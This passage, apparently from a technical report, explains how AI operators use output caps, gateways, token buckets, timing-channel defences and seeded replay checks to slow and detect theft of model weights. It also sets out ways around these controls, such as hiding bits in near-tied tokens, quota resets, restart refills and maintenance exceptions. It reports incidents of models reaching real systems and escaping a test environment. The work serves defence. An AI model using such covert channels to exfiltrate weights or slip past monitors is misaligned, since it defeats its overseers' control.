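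Arithmetic coding reproduces every word, but a user often needs only the content. Rinberg and colleagues therefore asked Anthropic's Claude Opus to solve a problem in full and then rewrite its answer as briefly as possible. On competition mathematics, the compression ratio was 0.073 for the original answers and 0.039 for the rewritten ones. Making ten rewrites and sending the most compressible one lowered the ratio to 0.034.

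The rewritten answers were about a quarter as long as the originals, but the ratio only halved. Rewriting removes stock phrases such as "Step 1" and "Therefore", which a predictor compresses to almost nothing anyway, and the remaining words are harder to predict.

Choosing the most compressible answer changed accuracy by only a few percentage points on the mathematics and programming tests. Rinberg and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were still clear or good for teaching. A student who wants to understand a proof may need the steps that a short version leaves out.

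### Ten yes-or-no answers

Rinberg and colleagues also tried a version of Twenty Questions. Claude Haiku, a smaller model, first attempted a problem and wrote ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution, such as whether it had applied a tax to the right items. Opus answered them, and Haiku revised its solution.

Only Opus's answers have to cross the boundary, because the inner data centre can reproduce the questions by running an identical copy of Haiku on the same problem. The total output is ten bits, compared with about 18,000 for a typical full answer from Opus to a competition mathematics problem.

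Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku initially could not, the method corrected Haiku's answers on 23 to 72% in easier tests and 7 to 38% in harder ones.

However, Haiku also benefits from checking its own work. To measure this effect, Rinberg and colleagues ran a control in which Haiku answered its own questions, so no information came from Opus.

| Test | Problems | Corrected, Haiku answers | Corrected, Opus answers |
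|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Multiple-choice science (GPQA) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Expert questions (HLE) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

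On average, Opus's answers added only about two percentage points. The headline figure of 72% comes from a test with 12 problems, and most of that gain also appeared in the control. Opus had answered "yes" to every question on 31% of the problems that Haiku corrected.

Haiku's questions seem to be the main weakness. It sometimes checked every step of a solution that had started from a wrong assumption, and on programming problems it often asked about side issues instead of the bug. Asking 100 questions instead of 10 brought only small and inconsistent gains.

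When Opus also wrote the questions, Haiku corrected 51.5% of the programming problems and 13.1% of the expert questions. But the outer data centre has no copy of Opus, so it could not reproduce the questions Opus wrote. The inner data centre would have to send them out, which would take far more than ten bits.

### What the savings are worth in days

If the operator lowers the cap to match the compressed traffic, a theft takes proportionally longer. Rinberg worked out the times for a 1 TB model whose users need 1 TB of text a day and for the 100 MB adapter from the earlier example, rounding some of them down.

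| Method | Compression ratio | Time to leak the model | Time to leak the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1 | 1 day | 2.4 hours |
| Shared weak model | 0.18 | 5 days | 12 hours |
| Shared weak model with topic adapters | 0.09 | 10 days | 1 day |
| Short rewriting, then compression | 0.034 to 0.039 | 20 days | 2 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.0006 to 0.004 | 250 days | 25 days |

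The rows are not strictly comparable, because the middle two ratios come from chatbot conversations and the last two from tests with short, checkable answers. All the times assume that the thief uses the whole allowance and that the cap leaves no room above average traffic. If the operator sets the cap at twice the average traffic to handle busy periods, all the times in the table halve.

Rinberg says the question-asking method is not ready for production because it works for only some answers. An operator could send the rest by ordinary compression, but they would soon make up most of the traffic. If ten bits were enough for half of all answers and the rest had a compression ratio of 0.09, the average ratio would be 0.047 and the theft would take 21 days. Even if the method worked for nine answers in ten, the theft would take 79 days, compared with 250 if it worked for all of them.

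The operator would also need to know which answers had failed. In the main experiment, Opus saw the correct solution before it answered Haiku's questions, but a real service has no correct solution to consult. Rinberg and colleagues did not test open-ended tasks such as writing advice, where a correct answer is hard to define.

Exact compression is closer to practical use, but it requires both copies of the weak model to produce exactly the same probabilities. Small rounding differences between computers can change these probabilities, and one mismatch can garble everything after it. Rinberg and colleagues suggest restarting the code at regular intervals so that an error damages only one block, but they consider the problem unsolved.

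These methods do much less to protect secrets that are text. They help protect weights because weights are harder to compress than ordinary writing. But the same weak model that compresses customers' answers may compress a confidential report about as well. If it shrinks both to a tenth of their size, a cap ten times lower gives the report no extra protection, because a thief also needs only a tenth as many bits.

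### Keeping text inside the boundary

Some text doesn't have to leave at all, and keeping it inside requires no new compression method.

**Prompts** are the easiest to deal with. The outer data centre already has the user's question and any attached files, so the inner one can refer to them by ID number. For an agent with 25 input tokens per output token, sending the input back would multiply the outgoing text by 26. The operator has to store prompts on the outer side until the answer arrives, which adds some complexity and creates another place where customers' data must be protected.

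**Reasoning** can be much longer than the answer. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, keeping the reasoning inside the data centre cuts the output by 91%. But users and outside auditors can then no longer read how the model reached its answer. Greenblatt suggested leaving most reasoning in the data centre and sending it out only when a monitoring AI flags it for review. An agent may also need its earlier reasoning in later steps, so the inner data centre has to store and track it.

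A service that generates several answers and picks the best can keep the **rejected drafts** inside the boundary. If it generates eight, it sends out only one. The choice then has to be automatic, so users can't compare the drafts themselves. Greenblatt recommended storing all the drafts for possible inspection, which requires storage and reviewers inside the boundary.

Heavy users can work in a separate data centre next to the one that holds the model weights. Greenblatt proposed limiting traffic from the data centre with the weights to this intermediate one, and from there to the outside world. A researcher could run millions of queries in the intermediate data centre and take out only a table of results. Greenblatt also suggested subsidising outside customers who move their work there.

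A few people can account for a large amount of text. Sunil's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s top user consumes 100 billion tokens a month* (2026) reports that figure for OpenAI's heaviest user, and TechNews' *奧特曼曝 OpenAI 內部 token 用量冠軍，每月消耗 1,000 億 token* (2026) reports that this user is inside the company. If the user has 25 input tokens per output token, that would be about 8 GB of output a month, as much as 8,500 average text users. Staff are also easier to move inside than customers, although they could not use their own computers and software for this work, and the operator would have to control what they take out.

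Some ways of reducing output make users wait longer. Chat services normally show an answer as the model writes it, but a shorter rewrite can't begin until the full answer exists. With ordinary compression, a service can still send text in small pieces, but each piece needs an address and other delivery information. At 0.1 bits per token, ten tokens take up one bit, while the standard internet headers on a message take up at least 320 bits. Greenblatt proposed combining pieces of many users' answers, perhaps 128 at a time, and designing a more compact message format. Users would then see about ten tokens appear at once.

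### Images, audio and video

A service that also produces images can lose all these savings. The theft times in the earlier GPT-4 example imply about 1.5 MB per image, as much data as an average user's text over 50 days. By mid-2026, people had made more than 50 billion images with Google's Nano Banana, according to Alphabet, Google's parent company. At 1.5 MB each, they would total 75,000 TB.

Audio and video are also large. One minute of speech at 24 kilobits per second takes up 180 kB, compared with less than half a kilobyte for the same words as tokens. A minute of video at 5 megabits per second takes up about 37 MB, as much as more than three years of text for an average user.

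An operator can avoid much of this by sending text across the boundary and generating the speech outside, with a voice model that is not worth stealing. Similarly, the inner data centre can send the numbers for a chart, and ordinary software outside can draw it. This doesn't work when the image or video model itself must be kept secret. The operator then has to run that model behind a separate boundary with a much higher cap, so that its traffic doesn't raise the cap for the text model.

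## Enforcing the limit outside the model

To enforce an output limit, an operator needs a meter that counts what leaves and blocks anything over the limit. The meter can be a few lines of software or a slow cable. It is useful only if an adversary can't change or bypass it, so the operator must place it carefully.

### Where to put the meter

The easiest place to enforce the limit is the serving software, the program that runs the model and returns its answers. This software can apply a token quota that ends each reply after 500 tokens and refuses further requests after 100,000 tokens in a day. The quota also limits a misaligned model, because the software samples the model's tokens and sends them out. But an attacker who compromises the server controls the software and can switch the quota off.

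A gateway is a separate machine that forwards an agent's messages. It can read them, so it can also enforce format restrictions and a list of approved destinations. An attacker who controls the agent's server still has to send data through the gateway, as long as the server has no other route out and its passwords don't also work on the gateway.

A network device, such as a firewall, counts the data from every machine behind it, including the gateway. It usually can't read encrypted messages, so it can limit only how much data leaves and where it goes. Someone who steals a network administrator's password can raise the limit.

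A remote attacker cannot raise the top speed of a physical link, whatever software they control. A link that carries at most 10 megabits per second takes more than nine days to send 1 TB.

| Meter | What it can count | Who can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Token quota | tokens for each user | anyone who controls the server |
| Gateway | messages for each account and destination | anyone who controls the gateway |
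| Network device | bytes from each machine | anyone with a network administrator's password |
| Physical link | total bytes | someone with access to the building |

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. The agent's code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the user's own. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's operating system, so they would still work if the agent took full control inside the virtual machine.

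The meters that are hardest to defeat also have the least information about the data they count. The 10-megabit link would delay a theft of model weights by days but would barely protect an encryption key. An operator with both kinds of secret therefore needs a gateway to restrict individual messages and a physical link to limit the total.

### Token buckets

Traffic comes in bursts, so a fixed per-second limit would interrupt users at busy moments. A token bucket allows short bursts but limits the total over longer periods. Its "tokens" are credits for sending data, not pieces of text.

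1. The bucket holds credit for up to *B* bytes, which is the burst size.
2. It refills at *r* bytes per second until it is full.
3. Each message uses up credit equal to its size. If there isn't enough, the meter delays or rejects the message.

An adversary who starts with a full bucket and uses every credit can send the following amount in *t* seconds:

$$\text{worst-case leak} = B + r\,t$$

With a burst size of 10 GB and a refill rate of 1 MB per second, the server can send 13.6 GB in the first hour, almost four times what the refill rate alone would allow. But a thief would still need 11.5 days to send 1 TB, and the burst shortens that by less than three hours.

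The burst size matters much more for small secrets. To keep an agent within the earlier leak budget of 128 bits in 30 days, the operator could allow a burst of eight yes-or-no answers and refill the bucket at four answers a day. The agent could then send at most 8 + 30 × 4 = 128 bits. A burst of 100 answers would require a refill rate below one answer a day.

Some operators use a daily quota that resets at midnight. An agent can then send two days' worth of data within minutes by using up one day's quota just before midnight and the next day's just after. A token bucket with a small burst size prevents this.

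The meter also has to keep its remaining credit across restarts. If each restart refills the 10 GB bucket, an attacker who can trigger 100 restarts can send 1 TB almost as fast as the network allows.

The meter should count all data on the link, including message headers and error reports. Greenblatt noted in the proposal for Redwood Research that this is easier than making sure an attacker can't hide data in the headers.

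### Adding up the caps

A thief can collect different parts of a secret through different accounts, servers and sites, so the operator has to add up the caps across all of them. Even with a limit of 30 kB a day per account, 200,000 accounts can receive a total of 6 GB a day. A thousand servers that each send 1 MB per second can send 1 TB in 17 minutes.

The same applies to a company that keeps copies of its model at ten sites. If each site can send 50 GB a day, an attacker needs 20 days to steal a 1 TB model from one site, but only two days to steal a different tenth of it from each site.

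To keep the 20-day delay, the company would have to limit each site to 5 GB a day and lower every site's limit whenever it opened a new site. A busy site also couldn't use a quiet site's spare allowance. A central system could move allowances between sites, but an attacker who controlled it could raise all the limits at once.

### Limits at the building's edge

Greenblatt's version limits the output of a whole data centre. Rinberg explains the idea using a single wire that connects the data centre to the outside world. With one exit, the operator has only one meter to protect and no separate caps to add up. Greenblatt thought a highly committed civilian organisation could securely track and control a data centre's uploads against all but extreme attacks, while still letting staff log in remotely and install software.

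An attacker would then have to remove the data physically. Greenblatt's examples include drilling through the walls, getting staff to smuggle out storage devices, and hiding a small robot in the building during construction. Greenblatt considered it a big win to force attackers into such methods.

A similar limit appears in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI systems from the most capable state attackers. The standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 RAND report.

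Under the draft standard, the weights stay in a "weight enclave", a group of computers in one building that run only approved software. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave. The enclave is part of a larger network with no internet connection, so data that gets past the limit is still inside the company. This arrangement is mainly for a company that uses its best model for its own research, since outside customers couldn't reach the model.

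Thiergart and colleagues don't specify the limit, but they say it should depend on the size of the model and the threat, and should make theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales". They also require other controls when the model isn't much larger than the output its users need.

One proposal for reducing the output is to have the protected model write only a high-level plan for an experiment. A less capable model outside the enclave would then write the code and run it.

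Any data too large to send under the limit has to travel on encrypted storage devices. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, because the sites would have to exchange large updates by courier. Thiergart and colleagues list this as a major open question. Couriers also create another way for a model to leak, since one large drive can hold several copies of a 1 TB model.

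The draft thanks security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but notes that they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

### Limits between computers

Some researchers have also proposed bandwidth limits inside a data centre as a way for a company to show a foreign government or regulator that it is not training a large new model. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), a project for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, studies this use.

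Their method relies on the fact that computers training a model together have to keep exchanging updates to its weights, while computers answering users' questions can work separately. On a test network of two machines with two chips each, training used 2 to 3 GB per second between the machines, and text answers averaged about 10 kB per second. The researchers concluded that a limit of 1 MB per second would stop their training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

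This limit would be far too high to prevent theft. If 100 machines could each send 1 MB per second out of the building, together they could send out a 1 TB model in less than three hours.

Their figures are still useful for setting an output cap. They estimate that a group of 72 chips running DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights, produces at most about 1.4 MB of text per second. At that rate, the total output would equal the size of the model, stored at one byte per weight, in about five and a half days. An operator that wants to delay theft for longer needs a cap below the hardware's full output.

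### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic announced egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. These limits restrict how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as "preliminary" and more experimental than the company's other security measures.

The company expected the limits to become low enough over time that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult. It also said that introducing the limits had forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect attacks. It saw them as a step towards possibly keeping the weights on a network with no outside connection.

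In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* listed egress limits first among ten controls that protect its model weights. It claimed only that they make theft slower and easier to detect. Anthropic gave no rate in either description, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), egress limits are still among the ten controls. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of them from the public version without saying which six, so readers can't tell whether the egress limits have known weaknesses.

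These protections are not meant to stop state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws, or insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. ai.rud.is also reports that Anthropic thinks the risk increases as it uses computers from more providers, some with weaker security than others. With an egress limit, each extra provider adds an exit that must be metered, and that exit's cap adds to the total amount of data that can leave.

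Anthropic has since added a stricter rule. Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This sets a limit of zero on any connection that nobody has approved, which a meter covering only known connections would miss.

### Hiding the size and timing of messages

An operator can reduce the timing and size channels described earlier by making messages more uniform, but users then wait longer or the network carries more data.

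**Padding** adds filler to make every message the same length. If messages range from 1 to 4,096 bytes, their length can carry 12 bits. If the gateway pads them all to 4,096 bytes, the length carries none, but a 1,000-byte message grows to about four times its size. Allowing three standard sizes would require less filler but let each message's length carry up to 1.6 bits.

Padding hides the length only from someone who can't decrypt the message. The gateway also has to create the padding itself, because a compromised server could put stolen data in it.

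**Batching** holds messages back and releases them together. In the earlier example, an agent that could choose the millisecond within an hour at which to send a message could signal 21.8 bits. If the gateway releases messages only every ten minutes, the agent can choose among only six release times and signal at most 2.6 bits. Batching at this interval makes users wait an extra five minutes on average.

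The number of messages in a batch is also a signal. If a batch can hold up to 15 messages, the number can carry four bits per batch, or 576 bits a day. The gateway can hide this signal from someone watching the network by filling each batch with dummy messages. It should also sort the messages so their order carries no information.

**The Pump** deals with signals sent against the main flow of data. Kang and Moskowitz designed it at the US Naval Research Laboratory in 1993 for a public system that sends messages to a secret one. The public system needs to know that each message has arrived, but a program on the secret side could signal back by delaying its acknowledgements.

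The Pump sits between the two systems, stores each incoming message and sends the acknowledgement itself after a random delay. The average delay follows the secret system's recent speed. Since that average covers many messages, one deliberate delay by the secret system hardly changes it.

How much still leaks depends on the settings. If the waiting times follow an exponential distribution and the secret system can vary the average only between one and two seconds, each acknowledgement can carry less than a tenth of a bit. It could carry a full bit if the secret system could choose a wait of exactly one or two seconds. The public system has to work at roughly the secret system's average speed, but it would have to anyway once the storage was full.

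**Predictive mitigation**, which Askarov, Zhang and Myers proposed in 2010, sends messages on a schedule and changes the schedule only when a message isn't ready in time. In a simple version, the gateway sends one message every second. Each time no message is ready, it leaves that slot empty and doubles the interval, first to two seconds, then to four, and so on.

An observer who knows these rules learns nothing from a message that arrives on schedule. The only signal is which slots are empty, and each interval length can have only one empty slot. In one day, the first empty slot could be any of 86,400, the second any of at most 43,200, and so on. Multiplying these counts gives the maximum number of patterns, which is enough to encode about 145 bits in a day or 196 bits in a week.

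Askarov and colleagues showed that, with doubling, the total leak grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the running time. By comparison, an agent that can choose between one-second and two-second pauses can signal about 60,000 bits a day.

The disadvantage is that once an agent's schedule slows down, it stays slow. After six empty slots, the agent can send only one message every 64 seconds. The operator can let the schedule speed up again, but each change gives the observer more information.

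Even 145 bits is enough to leak a 128-bit key. To protect such a secret from someone watching the network, the gateway can send messages on a fixed schedule, using a dummy whenever no real message is ready, so that the timing carries no information. At one 4,096-byte message per second, this uses 354 MB a day even if the agent does nothing.

### How boundaries fail

Operators often need to make exceptions for maintenance. Servers send out backups, activity logs and, after a crash, copies of their memory, which may contain model weights. If these transfers bypass the meter, an attacker can disguise a theft as one of them. The operator can instead cap each type of transfer separately and count them all toward the total.

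Sarbakysh and Moskvin had a similar problem when loading a model onto their test machines exceeded the 1 MB per second limit. If an operator lifts the limit for such transfers, a thief can use the same exception to move the model out. An egress limit can avoid this by restricting only outbound data, so models can still enter at full speed.

An alarm without a hard limit may also be too slow. Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured traffic every 15 seconds and averaged it over five minutes. Their network link could carry 100 gigabits per second, enough to move 1 TB in 80 seconds, so a thief could finish before the average was ready.

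An approved destination can be unsafe too. Claude Cowork's gateway originally checked only the address where data was being sent. One approved address belonged to Anthropic's own online service, and an outside researcher showed that a user's files could end up in a stranger's account there. Anthropic changed the gateway to check the account as well. The company now advises developers to treat each approved address as permission to use everything available there.

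Anthropic had written the gateway itself, while the standard software that isolated the agent worked as intended. A meter that only counts bytes has less code to get wrong and is easier for others to check.

A wrong setting can remove a boundary altogether. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error in another organisation's test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

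Two other cases that summer had different causes. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given a model internet access, so no boundary failed when the model acted on real systems. OpenAI reported that its models had used an unknown software flaw to leave a sealed test environment, so a correct configuration isn't always enough.

An output cap designed to protect model weights would probably not have prevented any of these incidents, because breaking into a computer can take very little data. A separate device that blocked all outside connections could still have stopped the models in the misconfigured tests.

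Anthropic now asks outside testers to block internet access by default, allowing only a connection to the service that runs the model, and to verify this before every test. According to its February 2026 report, the company also runs automatic tests on its own network to confirm that machines can't communicate when they shouldn't be able to.

An operator can test an output cap in the same way, by trying to send harmless data faster than the limit allows. It can also compare the meter's total with that of another device further out. If the meter has counted 40 GB and the outer device 55 GB from the same machines, 15 GB has bypassed the meter. Neither count includes data on removable drives, so staff have to record and check each drive that leaves.

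Without such checks, the operator may have to search old records to find out whether a boundary failed. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after the July incidents, according to a letter from the office of US Rep. Casar. The office asked what period and which models those runs covered, and whether the company could now confirm that there had been no other incidents.

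## Estimating and reducing what can be hidden in ordinary text

An output cap limits how much text leaves a system, but a thief who wants to stay unnoticed can use only part of that text for stolen data. The hidden rate is the number of secret bits each token of ordinary-looking output carries. If an operator can lower this rate, a theft takes longer under the same cap.

### The prisoners' problem

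The scientific study of steganography began in 1983, when Gustavus Simmons presented *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984). In the paper, two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but all their messages pass through the warden. If the warden finds anything encrypted, both go into solitary confinement, so they have to hide that they are sending secret messages at all. In a theft of model weights, the compromised server is Alice, an outside customer is Bob, and the operator is the warden.

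Authentication codes are extra bits that prove who sent a message. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons explained that a sender can use some of these bits to carry a secret if the receiver accepts weaker authentication. With 20 authentication bits, a forger has about a 1 in a million chance of guessing a valid code. If the sender uses 12 of them for a secret, that chance rises to 1 in 256, but the open message stays the same.

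Agents also produce values that are supposed to look random, such as reference numbers. An agent that can choose a 128-bit reference number can put a 128-bit key in it, and the result will look like any other. An operator can close this channel by having trusted software generate these values.

### How detectable a hidden message is

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's task as a statistical test. Honest messages follow one probability distribution, *P*<sub>C</sub>, and messages with hidden content follow another, *P*<sub>S</sub>. Cachin measured the difference between them by their relative entropy:

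$$D(P_C\,\|\,P_S)=\sum_x P_C(x)\,\log_2\frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

If the relative entropy is zero, the two distributions are identical and the warden can only guess. If it is *D* bits, a warden who never accuses an honest sender must miss at least a fraction 2^(−*D*) of the hidden messages.

In the earlier expense claims example, an honest agent approves 99 in every 100 claims. If a signalling agent approves only half, the relative entropy is 0.92 bits per decision, so a warden who sees one decision must miss the signal at least 53% of the time. Relative entropy adds up across independent decisions, so after ten it reaches 9.2 bits and the minimum miss rate falls to about 1 in 600.

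An agent that approves 98 in every 100 is much harder to catch. The relative entropy is only 0.0045 bits per decision, so after 100 decisions the warden will still miss at least 73% of such agents.

### The entropy limit

A sender who matches honest behaviour exactly can't hide more bits than the cover's entropy, because the receiver has to recover the secret from the cover. For the expense claims, this is at most 0.08 bits per decision.

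The entropy limit applies only when the sender must avoid detection by a warden who knows what honest behaviour looks like. Any other sender can send a full bit each time.

In the compression tests described earlier, a weak model compressed chatbot answers to between 1.5 and 3 bits per token, which gives a rough estimate of their entropy. At that rate, a 714-token answer could hide roughly 1,000 to 2,000 bits without looking unusual, compared with the 11,900 bits given by the log₂ N bound. These estimates are probably somewhat high, because a better predictor would compress the same text further. Even 1,000 bits is enough for almost four 256-bit keys.

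### The square root law

Most senders don't know exactly what honest covers look like, so their changes leave statistical traces. The amount they can safely hide therefore grows only with the square root of the cover's size.

Suppose a writer uses "big" and "large" equally often in honest text, but picks "large" 60% of the time in places used to hide a message. Over 10,000 choices, the count of "large" in honest text typically differs from its average by about 50. Using 100 of those choices to hide a message adds about 10 to the count, which a warden can't distinguish from chance, but using 5,000 adds about 500.

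With a million choices, the normal variation is about 500. The writer can change 1,000 choices and add only 100 to the count, which is the same fraction of the variation as before. A cover 100 times as long therefore hides only ten times as much.

*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) formally relates the size *m* of a hidden message to the number *n* of independent bits in its cover. If *m*/√*n* grows without limit, a warden can eventually detect the message with any required accuracy, but if it shrinks to zero, every test eventually becomes almost useless.

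Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, tested three ways of hiding data in digital images against four detection methods, and the results closely followed the square root law. Words in a text depend on the words before them, unlike the independent bits in Ker's theorem. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, extended the proof to a simple kind of dependence, in which each element depends on the one before it.

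The square root law requires the sender to have imperfect knowledge of the cover, so it may not apply to a compromised server. If it did, it would help the defender greatly, because the hidden rate would fall as traffic grew. *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (Ker, 2010) notes that perfect steganography is possible when the sender's knowledge is perfect. The amount a sender can hide then grows in proportion to the cover, so 100 times as much text can hide 100 times as much data.

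Ker doubted that anyone could know the exact distribution of real covers such as photographs. For a language model's output, the distribution is available on the server, which calculates the probability of every possible token to write the answer. An attacker who controls the server can use these probabilities to match honest text almost perfectly.

### What models can hide by themselves

A misaligned model has less control over its text than a compromised server does, and it can't read its own probabilities as a list of numbers. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski et al., 2025) found that leading models could not hide even short messages from a monitor under ordinary conditions, but could with extra help.

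Models have improved a great deal since then, so an operator should not use that result as an upper limit. It also does not apply to a compromised server, where ordinary software can hide the data and the model needs no skill at steganography.

### How a replay check works

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues designed the replay check in their 2025 verification study to detect altered serving software. The check relies on the random seed, which fixes the random numbers the software uses to draw tokens.

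Suppose a model has written "The cat sat" and gives "on" a probability of 60% and "beside" 40%. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and chooses "on" if the number is below 0.6. Without the seed, a checker can tell only that both words are plausible. If the seed gives 0.72, the correct word is "beside", and a server that sends "on" has broken the rules.

The check has four steps:

1. A gateway logs each request and answer, with the seed and the versions of the model and software.
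2. A separate, trusted machine picks some of the logged requests at random.
3. It runs the same model with the same seed and compares each token with the one the server sent.
4. Security staff investigate if the differences are too large or too frequent.

One different word would normally change everything the model wrote after it. The trusted machine avoids this by giving the model the server's actual text up to each point and checking only the next token. It can check all positions at once, so checking is about three to five times as efficient as writing the answer, or more for long texts.

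### Numerical noise

Two machines that are both running the model correctly can produce different tokens, even with the same seed. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server is handling at once.

In the example above, the server might calculate the probability of "on" as 60.000% and the trusted machine as 60.001%. If the random number is 0.600005, the server chooses "beside" and the trusted machine chooses "on". An attacker can hide a bit in the choice of word in such a near-tie, because either word could come from an honest calculation.

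Near-ties are uncommon. Rinberg and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when they repeated the calculation with the same seed. They also sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with a fixed seed. About 95% of the points in the resulting texts had only one continuation. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own machines, the figure was 99.8%.

An operator could remove the hiding place by making the calculations fully reproducible. Thinking Machines Lab has done this, but it took about 60% more computation. An option that takes less computation is to have the server choose between near-tied tokens by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. Either way, the operator still needs the logs and the trusted machine to catch a server that breaks the rules.

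Rinberg and colleagues score each token by how likely an honest server would be to produce it with the same seed, given normal rounding differences. A companion method, *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), uses similar comparisons to check whether a provider is running an open-weight model correctly. This second use gives operators a reason to build the system even if they consider weight theft unlikely.

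### The security game

To calculate how much an attacker could still leak, Rinberg and colleagues describe the theft as a game:

1. The attacker's two halves, a sender inside the server and a receiver outside, agree on a code.
2. The game draws a random secret of *n* bits, which stands in for the weights, and a random seed.
3. The sender sees the secret and the seed, and writes an answer of up to *ℓ* tokens.
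4. A warden who also knows the seed accepts or rejects the answer.
5. The attacker wins if the warden accepts the answer and the receiver recovers every bit of the secret.

A receiver who guesses blindly wins with probability 2^(−*n*). The warden's rule is "(α, ε)-exfiltration secure" if it rejects at most a fraction α of honest answers and no attacker beats blind guessing by more than ε.

Theorem 5.1 covers a warden who rejects any answer that is too surprising. The surprise of an answer is −log₂ of its probability on an honest server with the same seed, and the warden allows at most τ bits of surprise per token. The theorem then gives:

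$$\varepsilon \le \frac{2^{\ell\tau}-1}{2^n}$$

The proof counts the answers the warden would accept. Each has a probability of at least 2^(−*ℓτ*), and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so there are at most 2^(*ℓτ*) of them. By the log₂ N bound, one accepted answer can carry at most *ℓτ* bits.

For example, if answers have 500 tokens and the warden allows 0.1 bits of surprise per token, each answer can carry at most 50 bits. An attacker who tries to send a 256-bit key in one answer succeeds with probability at most 2^(−206). But six answers can carry up to 300 bits, which is enough for the whole key.

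The theorem is much less informative about false alarms. For a vocabulary of *V* tokens, it gives α = *V*^*ℓ* × 2^(−*ℓτ*), which is greater than 1 for any threshold below log₂ *V*. An operator therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate on honest traffic.

The bound assumes the receiver knows the seed. Rinberg and colleagues also proved tighter limits for a receiver who doesn't. If 2% of tokens have two acceptable choices and the rest have one, an attacker with limited time to search for favourable answers can send only slightly more than 0.02 bits per token. They warn that this is a simplification, because an attacker could look for prompts that produce more near-ties.

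### The measured limit

Rinberg and colleagues tested their scheme on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, using four models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. They sorted tokens into three groups:

- **Safe** tokens are ones an honest server could plausibly have produced with that seed.
- **Suspicious** tokens fail this test but are still among the model's most likely choices. With a cutoff of eight choices, each can carry at most three bits.
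- **Dangerous** tokens fail the test and are not among the most likely choices. Each could carry as many bits as the vocabulary allows.

The 0.5% figure mentioned earlier is for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 30 billion weights. It means an attacker can send less than 0.5% of the maximum, so a theft takes more than 200 times as long.

An attacker could reach the maximum in this comparison, about 16 bits per token, only by sending gibberish. An attacker who had to write natural text was already limited to roughly 1.5 to 3 bits per token. The checks reduce this to about 0.08 bits, which slows that attacker by a factor of about 20 to 40.

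Rinberg and colleagues define the false-positive rate in two ways. In the security game, it is the share of honest *answers* that the warden rejects. In the experiments, it is the share of honest *tokens* that the checks classify as dangerous, which they report as less than 0.01%. If this rate were exactly 0.01% and errors were independent, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one token classified as dangerous. Blocking all of these answers would disrupt the service.

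### Sampling and seeds

The trusted machine can catch a large theft by checking a random sample of answers. If an attacker has altered 1% of the answers, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one altered answer. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that checking fewer than 1 in 10,000 messages is enough, and that one chip could do the checking for about 200,000 chips that answer users.

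Small secrets can leak through much less traffic. At 0.08 bits per token, a 256-bit key fits in seven answers of 500 tokens. If the operator checks 1 answer in 10,000, it has only a 0.07% chance of checking any of the seven. To protect a key, the operator would have to check nearly every answer from any server that can read the key, ideally before the answers leave.

The sample must also be unpredictable. If the attacker knows which answers the trusted machine will check, the server can hide data in the others.

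The server must not choose the seed either. A server that can pick among 256 seeds can signal eight bits through its choice, and each answer will still match its replay. The same problem arises if the server can generate an answer repeatedly and choose which version to send. An outside customer who picks the seed doesn't know the weights, so the choice can't reveal them, but control over the seed could help the attacker find answers with many near-ties. Rinberg and colleagues advise operators not to let users set seeds.

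### Combining evidence from many answers

A patient attacker can change so few tokens that no single answer looks suspicious. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a way to combine weak evidence from many answers.

Depending on the model, 41 to 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatched token, so counting the answers with a mismatch is a poor way to detect tampering. The test therefore also measured how close the choice between tokens had been. An honest mismatch usually occurs when two tokens are nearly tied, so a mismatch with a wide gap is stronger evidence of tampering.

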